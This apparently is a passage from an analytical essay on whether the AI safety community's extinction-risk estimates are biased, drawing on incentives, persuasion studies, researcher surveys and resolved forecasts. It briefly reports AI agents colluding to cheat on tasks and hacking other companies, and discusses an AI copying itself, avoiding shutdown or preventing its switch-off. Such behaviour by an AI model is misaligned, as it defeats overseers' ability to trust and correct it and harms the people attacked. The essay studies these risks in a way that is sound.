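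Defenders now also have evidence about the danger itself. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reviews the year since Yudkowsky and Soares published a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents got onto the internet, worked together to cheat on tasks and hacked other companies. Luke thinks this has a lot in common with what members of the community had been predicting since the 2000s, long before any AI could do it.

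How much the incidents should raise an estimate depends on how much more likely they were in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that is not. If they were twice as likely, someone who previously said 5% should now say about 10%, and someone who said 23% should say about 37%. Both estimates rise by the same amount in log-odds, so the two people disagree as much as before. To show that 23% was the better starting point, defenders would need evidence that the people who said 5% had thought such incidents less likely than the community did.

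## The case that the community understates the risk

If the community saw the danger early, its estimate could be about right. Some members think published estimates are too low, because most people who discuss AI gain more from sounding calm than alarmed. Like selection for alarm, this is a claim about the bias *b*, but with the opposite sign.

### Bensinger's survey of incentives

Rob Bensinger made the argument group by group in the comments on Sempere's *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023). He asked what people in each group gain in the short run from what they say about AI.

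| Group | What Bensinger thought its members gain from | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Academics in general | Sounding respectable, and publishing in leading journals | They ignore the subject |
| Journalists | Sensational stories, but also agreeing with academics | Unclear |
| Machine-learning researchers | Money and status in a field that builds AI, and sounding moderate | They deny the danger or admit only minor risks |
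| Effective altruists around 2010 | Not sounding like cranks, and making progress on malaria and factory farming | They play the danger down |
| Effective altruists around 2023 | Agreeing with worried leaders and funders without sounding extreme | They give middling estimates |

He thought the machine-learning researchers mattered most, because outsiders defer to them, they far outnumber the people working on AI risk, and they can give the question more attention than journalists can. As evidence about the early effective altruists, he pointed to the first write-ups on AI by Open Philanthropy, a major funder of the field, which focused on milder risks and discussed an AI takeover briefly and abstractly. Later writing was much blunter, although he wasn't sure the evidence for a takeover had grown since 2014.

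Bensinger didn't think these incentives were very strong. He guessed that, at least among intellectuals, they produce somewhat more arguments against AI risk than for it.

His account of effective altruism in 2023 suggests a pressure that could raise stated estimates of risk as well as lower them. If 10% is the respectable answer, someone who privately thinks 1% has a reason to say a higher number, and someone who thinks 60% has a reason to say a lower one. If each moves halfway to 10% in log-odds, they will say about 3% and 29%. This makes members' answers more alike, but whether it raises or lowers the group's average depends on whether the average of their private estimates was below or above 10%.

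### An institute that began by wanting faster AI

Bensinger's main example of people becoming worried against their interests is his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). When its founders still hoped to speed up AI, their friends were mostly technology enthusiasts and libertarians who thought regulation did more harm than new inventions. Optimism about technology earned respect in that circle. Yudkowsky became worried within the institute's first few years. Its first big donor, Peter Thiel, had thought its staff were fellow optimists, and he stopped giving within a few years because he found them too gloomy.

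Bensinger doubted that alarm had brought MIRI more money than optimism would have, and said nobody there had foreseen that large funders would later share its worries. He added that people can be wrong without a financial incentive.

This is fairly good evidence that money didn't produce the founders' alarm. It is weaker evidence that they were right, since we hear about MIRI because its founders changed their minds. Other enthusiasts may have examined the same question just as carefully and remained enthusiastic. The incentives have also changed. By Bensinger's own account, someone who joined the field in 2023 could gain money and approval by being worried.

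### What people say and what they believe

Bensinger also thought that MIRI had more often understated its worry than overstated it, which he had come to regard as a mistake. But people can understate their worry and still overestimate the risk. In log-odds:

error of the published estimate = error of the private estimate + softening

Suppose members privately put the risk at 30% but publish 20%, which lowers their estimate by 0.54 in log-odds. If the evidence supports 5%, this caution makes the published figure more accurate, reducing the error from +2.10 to +1.56. If the evidence supports 50%, it makes the figure less accurate, moving the error from −0.85 to −1.39.

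Softening can also change what people believe, because they learn from one another's published figures. A newcomer who believes the published 20% and softens it by the same proportion in public will say 13%.

The best evidence of softening comes from policy work. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, describes urging the other guests at a dinner with an elected official to say what they really thought. The boldest of them suggested that future AI might help Iran to produce nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping out humanity was a much bigger worry, and that this could start in as little as three years.

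Soares also gives an example of how hard such evidence is to interpret. He had advised the drafters of SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, to say plainly that AI could cause extinction. They used milder language, and the governor vetoed the bill. A friend of his among the drafters concluded that the bill should have been milder still. Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken the bill for ordinary regulation, because nobody who feared extinction would ask companies only for annual reports. He admits that the veto didn't support one conclusion over the other.

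Cautious wording may also reflect real uncertainty. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, writing as lukeprog, said his own reading of the arguments since 2010 had been that superintelligence built under anything like current conditions would probably kill or disempower everyone, but that he was less sure after giving weight to others' views. He thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about how confident anyone can be about poorly understood technology, and much less about what is acceptable in polite company.

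In 2026 Bensinger complained again of a culture of "soft-pedaling" in and around Open Philanthropy and Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put the chance that things would go "really, really badly" at 25%, but only when an interviewer asked him, and Bensinger doubted that outsiders would know what the phrase meant. He thought people should judge a company by its average statement, giving more weight to the statements it publicises most. Bensinger was answering the blogger Scott Alexander, who thought the people Bensinger criticised spoke more mildly because they held milder views.

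Bensinger later apologised for making his criticism sound harsher and more general than he intended. He had also misread a critical review of Soares and Yudkowsky's book by William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped to found effective altruism. MacAskill called the risk of an AI takeover "enormously important", and Bensinger thought this might be a polite way of describing a chance of 1 in 10,000. A colleague who knew MacAskill thought his figure was perhaps 5%, which is 500 times higher. Vague language can hide a lot of worry, but if someone who has worked in the field for 13 years can misjudge a colleague this badly, impressions of who is hiding their worry aren't very reliable.

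### Safety researchers on company payrolls

Many safety researchers work for the companies whose products they worry about. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei has warned that the money in AI, "literally trillions of dollars per year", will tempt those companies' leaders to play down the risks.

A safety researcher at Google DeepMind described the more ordinary pressures in a discussion on LessWrong. He said press offices often insist on the right to edit podcast interviews, and an employee who says something inflammatory may lose permission to give more. He thought he could still say a fair amount about the dangers, but advised listeners to assume that anyone speaking publicly for a large company is holding something back. An Anthropic employee in the same discussion said they regularly called the AI race reckless when talking to colleagues, and that this hadn't hurt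 them. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about risk (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

Better evidence came in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In a post reproduced in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. If he is right, the risk estimates these companies' staff give in public are lower than what they believe. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports him saying that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer.

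But two of his former colleagues then said much the same under their own names while still working there. Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, said AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction and that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, notes that Marks was speaking in a personal capacity. In July, roughly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for slowing AI development, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

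So employment at an AI company doesn't reliably keep people quiet, at least in 2026. Marks's remark about seniority also counts against the view that company money makes people calm, since senior staff usually have the most money at stake. But senior staff may have joined early because they were already worried, or may know more about unreleased models. And nobody can tell from the people who spoke how many others kept silent.

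A University College London survey asked about 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI* that about 3% named existential risk, and that the share was about the same in industry and academia. If companies strongly suppressed worry, we might expect a lower share in industry. But the survey is a rough check on the wider field, because a researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance may still worry more about misuse, and "industry" includes many firms with no stake in superintelligence. People who expect AI to become very powerful may also be more likely to take jobs in industry, which could hide any effect of those jobs on how much they worry.

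### The critics' answer

Critics also point to incentives. People who work on AI safety owe their salaries, status and much of their sense of purpose to the belief that AI is dangerous. A researcher who concluded that the risk was one in a million would have to explain why anyone should keep funding the work, and might lose friends as well as a job.

Critics similarly accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of exaggerating the power of their products to raise their valuations and to attract regulation that would protect them from smaller rivals, Axios reports. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) mentions a common name for this, "doom marketing". Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Hubinger gave his estimate. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that some people thought he had blundered and others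 thought he was advertising. The company had a financial reason to want him quiet if the first group was right, but to want him to speak if the second was.

Status could also bias estimates in either direction. Qureshi, summarising an interview about Silicon Valley's culture, writes that "doomer" has become the lowest-status label there. Sempere thought that leaders of the AI safety community in the same region treated high risk estimates as a sign of rationality. Both could be right, because people mostly care what their own circle thinks. A safety researcher has a reason to sound calm if their friends are start-up founders, and may have a reason to sound worried if they live with other safety researchers.

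Members of the Effective Altruism Forum argued over these incentives in 2023, after Philip Tetlock and his colleagues published the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. One member suggested that the experts' estimates were higher than the superforecasters' because AI safety workers have a "giant financial and status incentive" to inflate the danger. Another member pointed out that the tournament had recruited experts on AI, who weren't necessarily safety workers.

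A third person was baffled by the idea of a giant incentive, and said that AI safety wouldn't be among the top thousand careers for someone who wanted to be rich and famous. The critic replied that safety workers' job security and status depend entirely on the risk being high. Someone else doubted the claim about job security, because people in the field have skills that other employers want, but thought status might matter.

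These replies partly address different questions. A career that is unlikely to make anyone rich can still give the people already in it a strong reason not to change their minds. But a programmer who could earn more elsewhere would risk little financially by deciding that AI is safe.

### When worried forecasters leave

The member who was baffled by the incentive story accepted that selection might raise safety researchers' estimates, but said it "cuts both ways". Perhaps only people who put the risk above 1% become safety researchers. In that case, forecasters who came to share that view may have left forecasting for safety work, and the remaining forecasters' estimates would be unusually low.

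This is a good objection to treating superforecasters as neutral judges, but the effect is probably small. In the earlier bell-curve example, removing the most worried tenth lowered the average only from 5% to about 4%. The people who leave are few and have extreme views, so their departure changes the safety researchers' average much more than the forecasters'.

About 99% of the forecasters would have to leave to bring their average down to 0.38%, the superforecasters' 2022 median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI. If the forecasters' estimates were twice as spread out, more than three quarters would still have to leave. Superforecasters might still underestimate the risk for other reasons, but a realistic number of departures can explain very little of the gap.

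The choice of which forecasters to ask could matter more. One forum member said they knew many excellent forecasters with much higher estimates, such as the group Samotsvety. Another doubted that this member had sampled forecasters better than Tetlock had. The objection is fair, because someone whose peers are worried about AI will tend to know forecasters who are worried too.

### Why a reversible story is no evidence

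Another forum member objected to this style of argument. They said one could just as easily claim that AI developers play down the risk because their profits depend on it, so "you can flip the sign". They added that one could tell the same story about experts on nuclear war or climate change. They thought motivated reasoning might well explain part of the gap between experts and superforecasters, but wanted further evidence.

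The objection is sound because we would expect to see the same incentives whether the community overestimates or underestimates the risk, just as we would expect the same average whether its members were selected for alarm or for early insight. In either case, safety workers' salaries would depend on the danger and AI companies would want to reassure their customers. Someone who was undecided before hearing both stories should still be undecided afterwards.

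That doesn't make incentives irrelevant. Their combined effect depends on how many people each one affects and how strongly:

average shift = (share of people affected × shift in their estimates), added up over all the incentives

Suppose 30% of the community works for AI companies, which lowers their estimates of the risk by 0.5 in log-odds, and the other 70% works for charities and institutes, which raises theirs by 0.3. The average shift is −0.15 + 0.21 = +0.06, so the community slightly overestimates the risk. If working for a company lowers estimates by 1 instead, the average shift is −0.09, and the community slightly underestimates it. Nobody knows how large these effects are, so both sides could agree about who has which incentive and still disagree about the direction of the error.

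### How to measure the pressures

Researchers could measure how much members of the community soften their views in public by randomly assigning them to give their estimates either anonymously or under their own names. If the named estimates were lower on average, the difference would be the amount of softening. With a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, about 55 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a softening from 30% to 20%. Detecting a shift of only 0.2 in log-odds would take about 390 people in each group. Those 780 people would be most of the field, which *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* puts at about 1,100 full-time workers.

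Anonymity wouldn't remove any effect a job has on what people sincerely believe. To measure that effect, researchers could follow people who narrowly won or narrowly missed a safety grant or a job at an AI company, since the two groups should be similar at the start. If the winners of safety grants later gave higher anonymous estimates of the risk than the people who just missed out, the critics would have evidence that safety funding makes people more worried. If the people who narrowly got company jobs became less worried than those who just missed out, the defenders would have evidence that company jobs make people less worried.

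The researchers would also need to check what the winners had learned since starting, because a new job or grant gives people information as well as money. Someone who joins an AI company may become more worried after seeing unreleased models, and someone with a safety grant may become calmer after studying the problem closely and finding it easier than they had feared. The researchers could separate the effect of information from the effect of money by giving everyone in the study the same briefing on recent evidence before asking for their estimates.

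## Evidence on what makes people worried about AI

Critics and defenders of the AI safety community disagree about whether its members became worried because of the evidence or because of temperament, such as a readiness to trust long abstract arguments.

The best way to find out would be the test suggested earlier, in which randomly chosen people study the arguments on both sides. A second random group would study something unrelated, to show how much people's answers change just from being asked twice.

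This random-exposure test would measure only part of the community's error. In log-odds:

community's error = (community's estimate − random readers' estimate) + (random readers' estimate − right answer)

Suppose the community puts the risk at 25%, randomly chosen people who have studied the whole case put it at 10%, and the evidence supports 5%. In log-odds, the community's error is then 1.10 + 0.75 = 1.85. The test would reveal only the 1.10 gap between the community and the people who studied the case, because both groups share the remaining 0.75 of error. An unsound argument can persuade almost everyone, so a study in which people become worried shows only that the arguments are persuasive.

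Researchers have run several studies that each supply a part of this test.

### Essays for blog readers

In 2016 Scott Alexander tested four essays about AI risk on readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex, and reported the results in *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*. He used the last digit of each reader's birth date to assign them one of the four essays or an unrelated essay about whether we live in a computer simulation. He removed the authors' names, and only about 10% of readers were pretty sure who had written theirs. Readers then rated their concern about AI risk from 1 to 10.

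The four essays about AI raised concern by about half a point. Alexander found no significant difference between them, but together they raised concern significantly more than the unrelated essay did. When he asked again a month later, about two thirds of the effect remained.

Because readers didn't choose their essay, the experiment is good evidence that reading about AI risk can cause worry. But they had chosen to read the blog, and only about 2% had never heard of the debate, while 60% already knew it fairly well. Alexander also didn't assign any essays that argued against worrying. A skilful advocate could probably raise people's concern by half a point whether or not the danger was real, so the experiment doesn't show whether the community selects for alarm or for early insight.

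One commenter suspected some readers were being polite to a writer they liked, and wondered whether a less popular blogger would get the same result. Alexander had asked only half the readers for a rating beforehand, so the others had no earlier rating to raise. The commenter replied that a polite reader would still give a higher rating after reading an essay that argued for concern.

Another commenter pointed out that 3,627 people took the first survey but only 2,347 took the second. The dropout can't explain the initial rise, which Alexander measured on the same day, but the figure for the following month depends on the 65% who came back.

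### Who gets the last word

AI Impacts came closer to testing ordinary people in 2024, with four small polls of about 570 Americans in total. It recruited them through Positly, an online platform, so they hadn't sought out the subject. Katja Grace describes the procedure in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* People estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated it again.

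The first poll listed counter-arguments under each argument. Grace reports answers from 40 people who saw the counter-arguments, of whom 21 lowered their estimates of AI risk, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. If the 28 people who changed their estimates had been equally likely to raise or lower them, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. In the main poll of 500 people, which left out the counter-arguments, 20% raised their estimates and 15% lowered them, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so this result is weaker evidence than the first poll's.

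The counter-arguments seem to have reversed the effect, though AI Impacts compared separate polls and didn't randomly assign people to see the counter-arguments. A commenter suggested adding a reply to each counter-argument, and thought this might reverse the effect again. If so, people were responding to whichever side they heard last.

Some of the changes in people's estimates were probably noise. One of the eleven arguments was just a dummy claim that AI might contribute a lot to making music, but people rated it the third most compelling. One person rated an argument four out of five and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

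The argument that experts take the risk seriously did worst at raising estimates. It gave 5% as an example of the experts' figures, and the same commenter guessed that this lowered people's estimates, since their median before reading anything was 11%. Grace called the polls "small and scrappy", and the short arguments they tested leave out much of the case. The polls can't separate the two kinds of selection, but they show that a proper test would have to account for the order in which people hear each side.

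A newer study covered a longer discussion, but its audience was much less typical. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed people at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares of MIRI argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI could cause extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counter-arguments, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed surveys both before and after the event.

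The attendees estimated the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI companies went largely unimpeded. Their median rose from 50% to 70%. People who knew less about the subject changed their minds more:

| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
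| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert (by their own account) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

All the groups began with similar estimates, and the less familiar groups ended with higher ones. If knowledge makes people worry, we might instead expect newcomers to start out calmer and then catch up with the experts. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to engage with the questions Kestin raised, such as whether models that learn from human writing might be easier to align with human values.

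But only two experts changed their answers, and the audience had chosen to attend. People who knew little about AI risk may have come only if they were already worried, while experts may have come out of professional interest. That could hide a link between knowledge and worry in the general population.

The study also had no control group, and the main speaker was one of its authors. The discussion covered both sides, but Soares answered the counter-arguments himself, roughly as the commenter on the AI Impacts polls had proposed. The rise in estimates fits the suspicion that having the last word influences people. We can't tell whether randomly chosen people would have reacted the same way, so the study can't distinguish selection for alarm from selection for early insight.

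### Sceptics who studied for 80 hours

The Forecasting Research Institute arranged a far more thorough exchange in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 11 sceptics and 11 worried experts read, talked and made forecasts over eight weeks. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried experts were recommended by effective altruists, including staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried participant spent 31.

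The sceptics and the worried group barely converged. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The gap shrank by about 8% in log-odds, and many participants didn't attribute their changes to arguments they had heard during the project.

The institute picked people for their opinions, so the project can't show what a random person would conclude. It does count against the simplest version of each side's story. If the sceptics had been calm only because they hadn't heard the case for danger, 80 hours should have worried them. If the other group had been worried only because they hadn't met good objections, arguing with superforecasters should have calmed them. Ignorance of the other side's arguments can't explain much of the gap either, since each group could summarise them well. (A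 commenter did notice one omission: the sceptics' summary left out the worried group's own leading point, that humanity's survival requires many things to go right.)

Most of the disagreement therefore seems to come from how people weigh arguments they have all heard. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The worried participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The worried participants also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated.

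One of the most informative questions the participants found was whether testers would discover by 2030 that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.

A habit of trusting long arguments is a kind of temperament. It would lead to selection for early insight if people who have it forecast better than others, and for alarm if they forecast worse. Rosenberg and colleagues proposed studying whether this habit is associated with accuracy, and whether it extends to subjects other than AI. A commenter thought the second question mattered a good deal, because people who trusted long arguments only about AI might be making excuses for an idea they were attached to.

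Another commenter doubted that temperament had much to do with it. They argued that sceptics can point out that nothing like an AI catastrophe has ever happened, while anyone who expects the future to differ from the past needs a longer argument to explain how. The first commenter agreed that this was probably the explanation, but replied that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong. They would have been more impressed if the superforecasters had moved to even 1% or 2%.

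The same commenter wondered whether academic philosophy teaches people to distrust persuasive arguments, since philosophers produce so many and agree on so little. Members of LessWrong have come to agree on some large questions, which may have made them trust arguments more. The commenter added that they might agree only because they have similar personalities.

The two groups may have differed in personality. The sceptics spent longer on each question and were more likely to meet deadlines, which suggests that they were more conscientious. Early reviewers guessed that the worried group was more open to new experiences. This is weak evidence, because there were only 22 participants and the institute had recruited them in different ways.

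General anxiety is a poor explanation for the gap, because the groups were much closer about the distant future. The worried group's median probability that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years was 40%, and the sceptics' was 30%. The sceptics also gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically valuable kinds of thinking by 2100. But their median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the worried group. Some of the agreement may come from the wording of the thousand-year question, which covers milder outcomes than an existential catastrophe, but people who were calm by nature would probably not have given a probability as high as 30%.

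The lack of convergence is less surprising given how other adversarial collaborations have gone. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that when scholars were asked whether their collaborations had changed anyone's beliefs, about 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated. People rarely abandoned their original theory, so we shouldn't infer much from either group's stubbornness on AI.

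### Whether the unworried know less

Surveys can show whether better-informed people worry more, though they can't easily show why. Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how well they knew various ideas from AI safety research in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* One idea was instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain sub-goals whatever their main goal is. For example, an AI that manages a warehouse can't do its job if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that even if nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

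Only 21% of the experts knew the concept well or fairly well, and another 63% had at most heard of it. (Field's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which doesn't match the detailed results.) The least worried experts tended to be the least familiar with safety concepts. One such concept is scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems more capable than humans. Among experts who knew about it, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

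Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the research. On this view, learning the research makes people worry, because concepts such as instrumental convergence show why switching off a capable AI could be hard. But worry could also lead people to read the research, since those who find the first arguments unconvincing have little reason to stay and learn the vocabulary. Field's correlations would look much the same in both cases, so they do little to show whether the community selects for early insight or for alarm.

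The correlations are also small. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated. Safety researchers, about 9% of the sample, could have produced most of that correlation. They were much less likely than the others to call the risks overstated. If they also scored 1.5 standard deviations higher on knowledge of the concept (a guess), the differences between the two groups alone would create a correlation of about −0.18. Safety researchers learn these terms for their work, whatever first made them worried.

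People can also have considered an idea without knowing the term for it. About half the experts thought advanced AI would spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, although most of them didn't know the term "instrumental convergence".

Field's survey also included an experiment. Each expert read one of four randomly chosen passages. Three warned about AI or other technologies, and one was a news article that didn't mention extinction. Worry rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got that far, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. A few minutes of reading may also affect worry much less than years of familiarity.

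The same puzzle appears in larger samples. Among Alexander's readers, familiarity with AI risk and concern about it correlated at 0.47. In the AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 9% among those who had thought a lot about the question and 5% among those who had thought little about it. Grace and colleagues noted that thinking about a topic presumably improves predictions, but that people may also think about it because they are concerned.

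In log-odds, the step from 5% to 9% is about a third of the distance from 5% to the 25% that leaders of the AI safety community gave at their 2026 summit. So even if extra thought caused the whole difference among AI researchers, most of the community's additional worry would need another explanation, perhaps much deeper study or selection.

### Who answers a survey about AI

Selection can also distort the surveys that people use to judge the AI safety community. If worried researchers are more likely to respond, the field will look more worried than it is. This participation bias matters because both critics and defenders compare the community's estimates with the surveyed AI researchers' median of 5%.

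Grace and colleagues took several steps to limit selection bias. They wrote to everyone they could reach who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". They offered $50 for about 16 minutes' work and sent at least four reminders. About 15% of the researchers responded, and 95% of those finished, so few can have quit when they reached the questions about extinction.

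The team also looked up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't. People working in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Industry researchers gave the same median extinction estimate as academics, so their lower response rate probably made little difference to the result. Researchers from Asia were also somewhat less likely to respond, but those who did gave a median of 10%, which suggests that the overall estimate would have been higher if more of them had responded.

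The most useful check comes from AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, where Grace reports that respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. People who have hardly thought about a subject are unlikely to answer a survey because they feel strongly about it. Only about 10% of respondents had thought about these effects a great deal.

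This is good evidence that AI safety enthusiasts didn't produce the 5% median, but it can't rule out participation bias. Suppose half the respondents put the risk at 5% or more, and people with this view were twice as likely to respond as everyone else. Then only a third of the researchers invited would hold it, and the true median would be below 5%. Such a large difference in response rates seems unlikely, since most people didn't know the survey would ask about extinction. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, but extinction didn't come up until the third page.

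Some researchers declined to take the survey because of their opinions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading association of AI researchers, who read the questions and decided not to take part. He thought many of them were written from the point of view of people who already feared extinction. Some required respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, complained that the questions about extinction did not specify how AI would cause it.

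Dietterich objects to an assumption in the general question about how good or bad advanced AI would be. The three questions directly about extinction or disempowerment didn't include that assumption, and their medians were 5% or 10%, so it doesn't explain the result. Van Erven's complaint is harder to answer. People who have to describe a mechanism might fail to think of a plausible one and lower their estimates, or think of several and raise them.

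Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the survey because she rarely answers unsolicited requests for work. She suspected that the survey attracted junior people, who get less email. The response figures partly support this, since researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average. But 59% of these highly cited respondents gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, compared with 58% of all respondents. The share was lower, at 48%, among people with at least 20 years in their field. Mitchell also objected that the survey left out the main AI ethics conferences, whose researchers might have had different priorities.

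Critics also distrust the survey's funding, which came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Open Philanthropy is a major funder of work on AI risk, so it might welcome a high estimate of that risk. Grace replies that money for this kind of survey is easy to find, so there is little reason to please any particular funder, and that much of this survey's funding went to respondents in order to reduce bias.

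Funders probably have more influence over which questions researchers ask than over how thousands of respondents answer them. The survey doesn't show whether respondents were worried because of evidence or temperament, and a median of 5% from people who have barely thought about the subject may be little more than a guess. But Grace and colleagues have published their questions and anonymised data, so a team with different funders could repeat the survey with different framing and check whether the median stays at 5%.

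## What resolved forecasts show about the direction of error

We cannot yet check estimates of extinction risk, but the people who give them have also made many forecasts about AI progress, some of which have resolved. If one camp's forecasts had repeatedly erred in the same direction, we would have some reason to suspect a similar bias in its estimate of the risk.

### The tournament's first answers

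The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 172 forecasting questions. By September 2025, 38 had resolved, including questions on bioweapons, nuclear weapons, green technology and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the results.

Superforecasters and domain experts both expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three language model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

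| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results had been independent, the probability of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 on the experts', which would favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how quickly language models improved, so the forecasters' errors were related, much like pollsters' errors in a single election. If one burst of progress decided all four questions, each group's probability for the whole set would be the lowest it gave to any one result, and the outcome would favour the experts by less than 4 to 1.

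On green technology, by contrast, the forecasters overestimated progress. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

The superforecasters therefore overestimated progress in hydrogen and underestimated it in AI, so a general habit of expecting too little change can't explain their errors. The experts' errors fit the idea that people go into fields whose prospects they overrate, since in both fields they expected more from the technology than the superforecasters did. Their higher expectations made them less accurate about hydrogen and more accurate about AI.

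Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The institute also found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks. So neither critics nor defenders can claim that the tournament's best forecasters tended to share their view of the risks.

Accuracy across so many subjects may be a poor test, though. Individual participants did worse than a simple rule of predicting no change, partly because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Such questions reward people who expect little to happen, and are much less useful for finding people who can recognise rare, large changes. The dispute about AI is over whether it will be one of those changes.

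### A correction of several decades

In 2015 AI Impacts used a selection argument to predict the direction of an error about when human-level AI would arrive. The argument did not address danger, but unlike most arguments of this kind, it can be tested against events.

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* starts from the idea that people's forecasts depend partly on their knowledge and partly on their general optimism. Optimists about AI are more likely to enter the field, and the most optimistic are more likely to work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. Experts should therefore expect human-level AI sooner than randomly chosen people would if they were equally well informed.

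AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* compares groups within a collection of published predictions. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers and 2101 for people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists. The groups were small, with only 13 predictions from AGI researchers and six from the last group.

AI Impacts accepted that expertise might explain the gaps, so it treated them as an upper limit on the effect of selection. It attributed most of any bias to the specialists because far more people stay out of a field than enter it, so selection shifts the outsiders' average less. It concluded that published forecasts were probably too early "by roughly decades".

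If experts had been that far off, we might expect their predicted dates to move later as evidence came in. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from shortly before AI Impacts made its argument. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the medians from two later surveys of AI researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the newest medians, from April and May 2026.

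| Who answered | Median date for human-level AI |
|---|---|
| Experts, in the survey by Müller and Bostrom | About 2040–2050 |
| AI researchers, 2022 | 2060 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 |
| Expert panel, 2026 | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 2047, if it arrives before 2100 |

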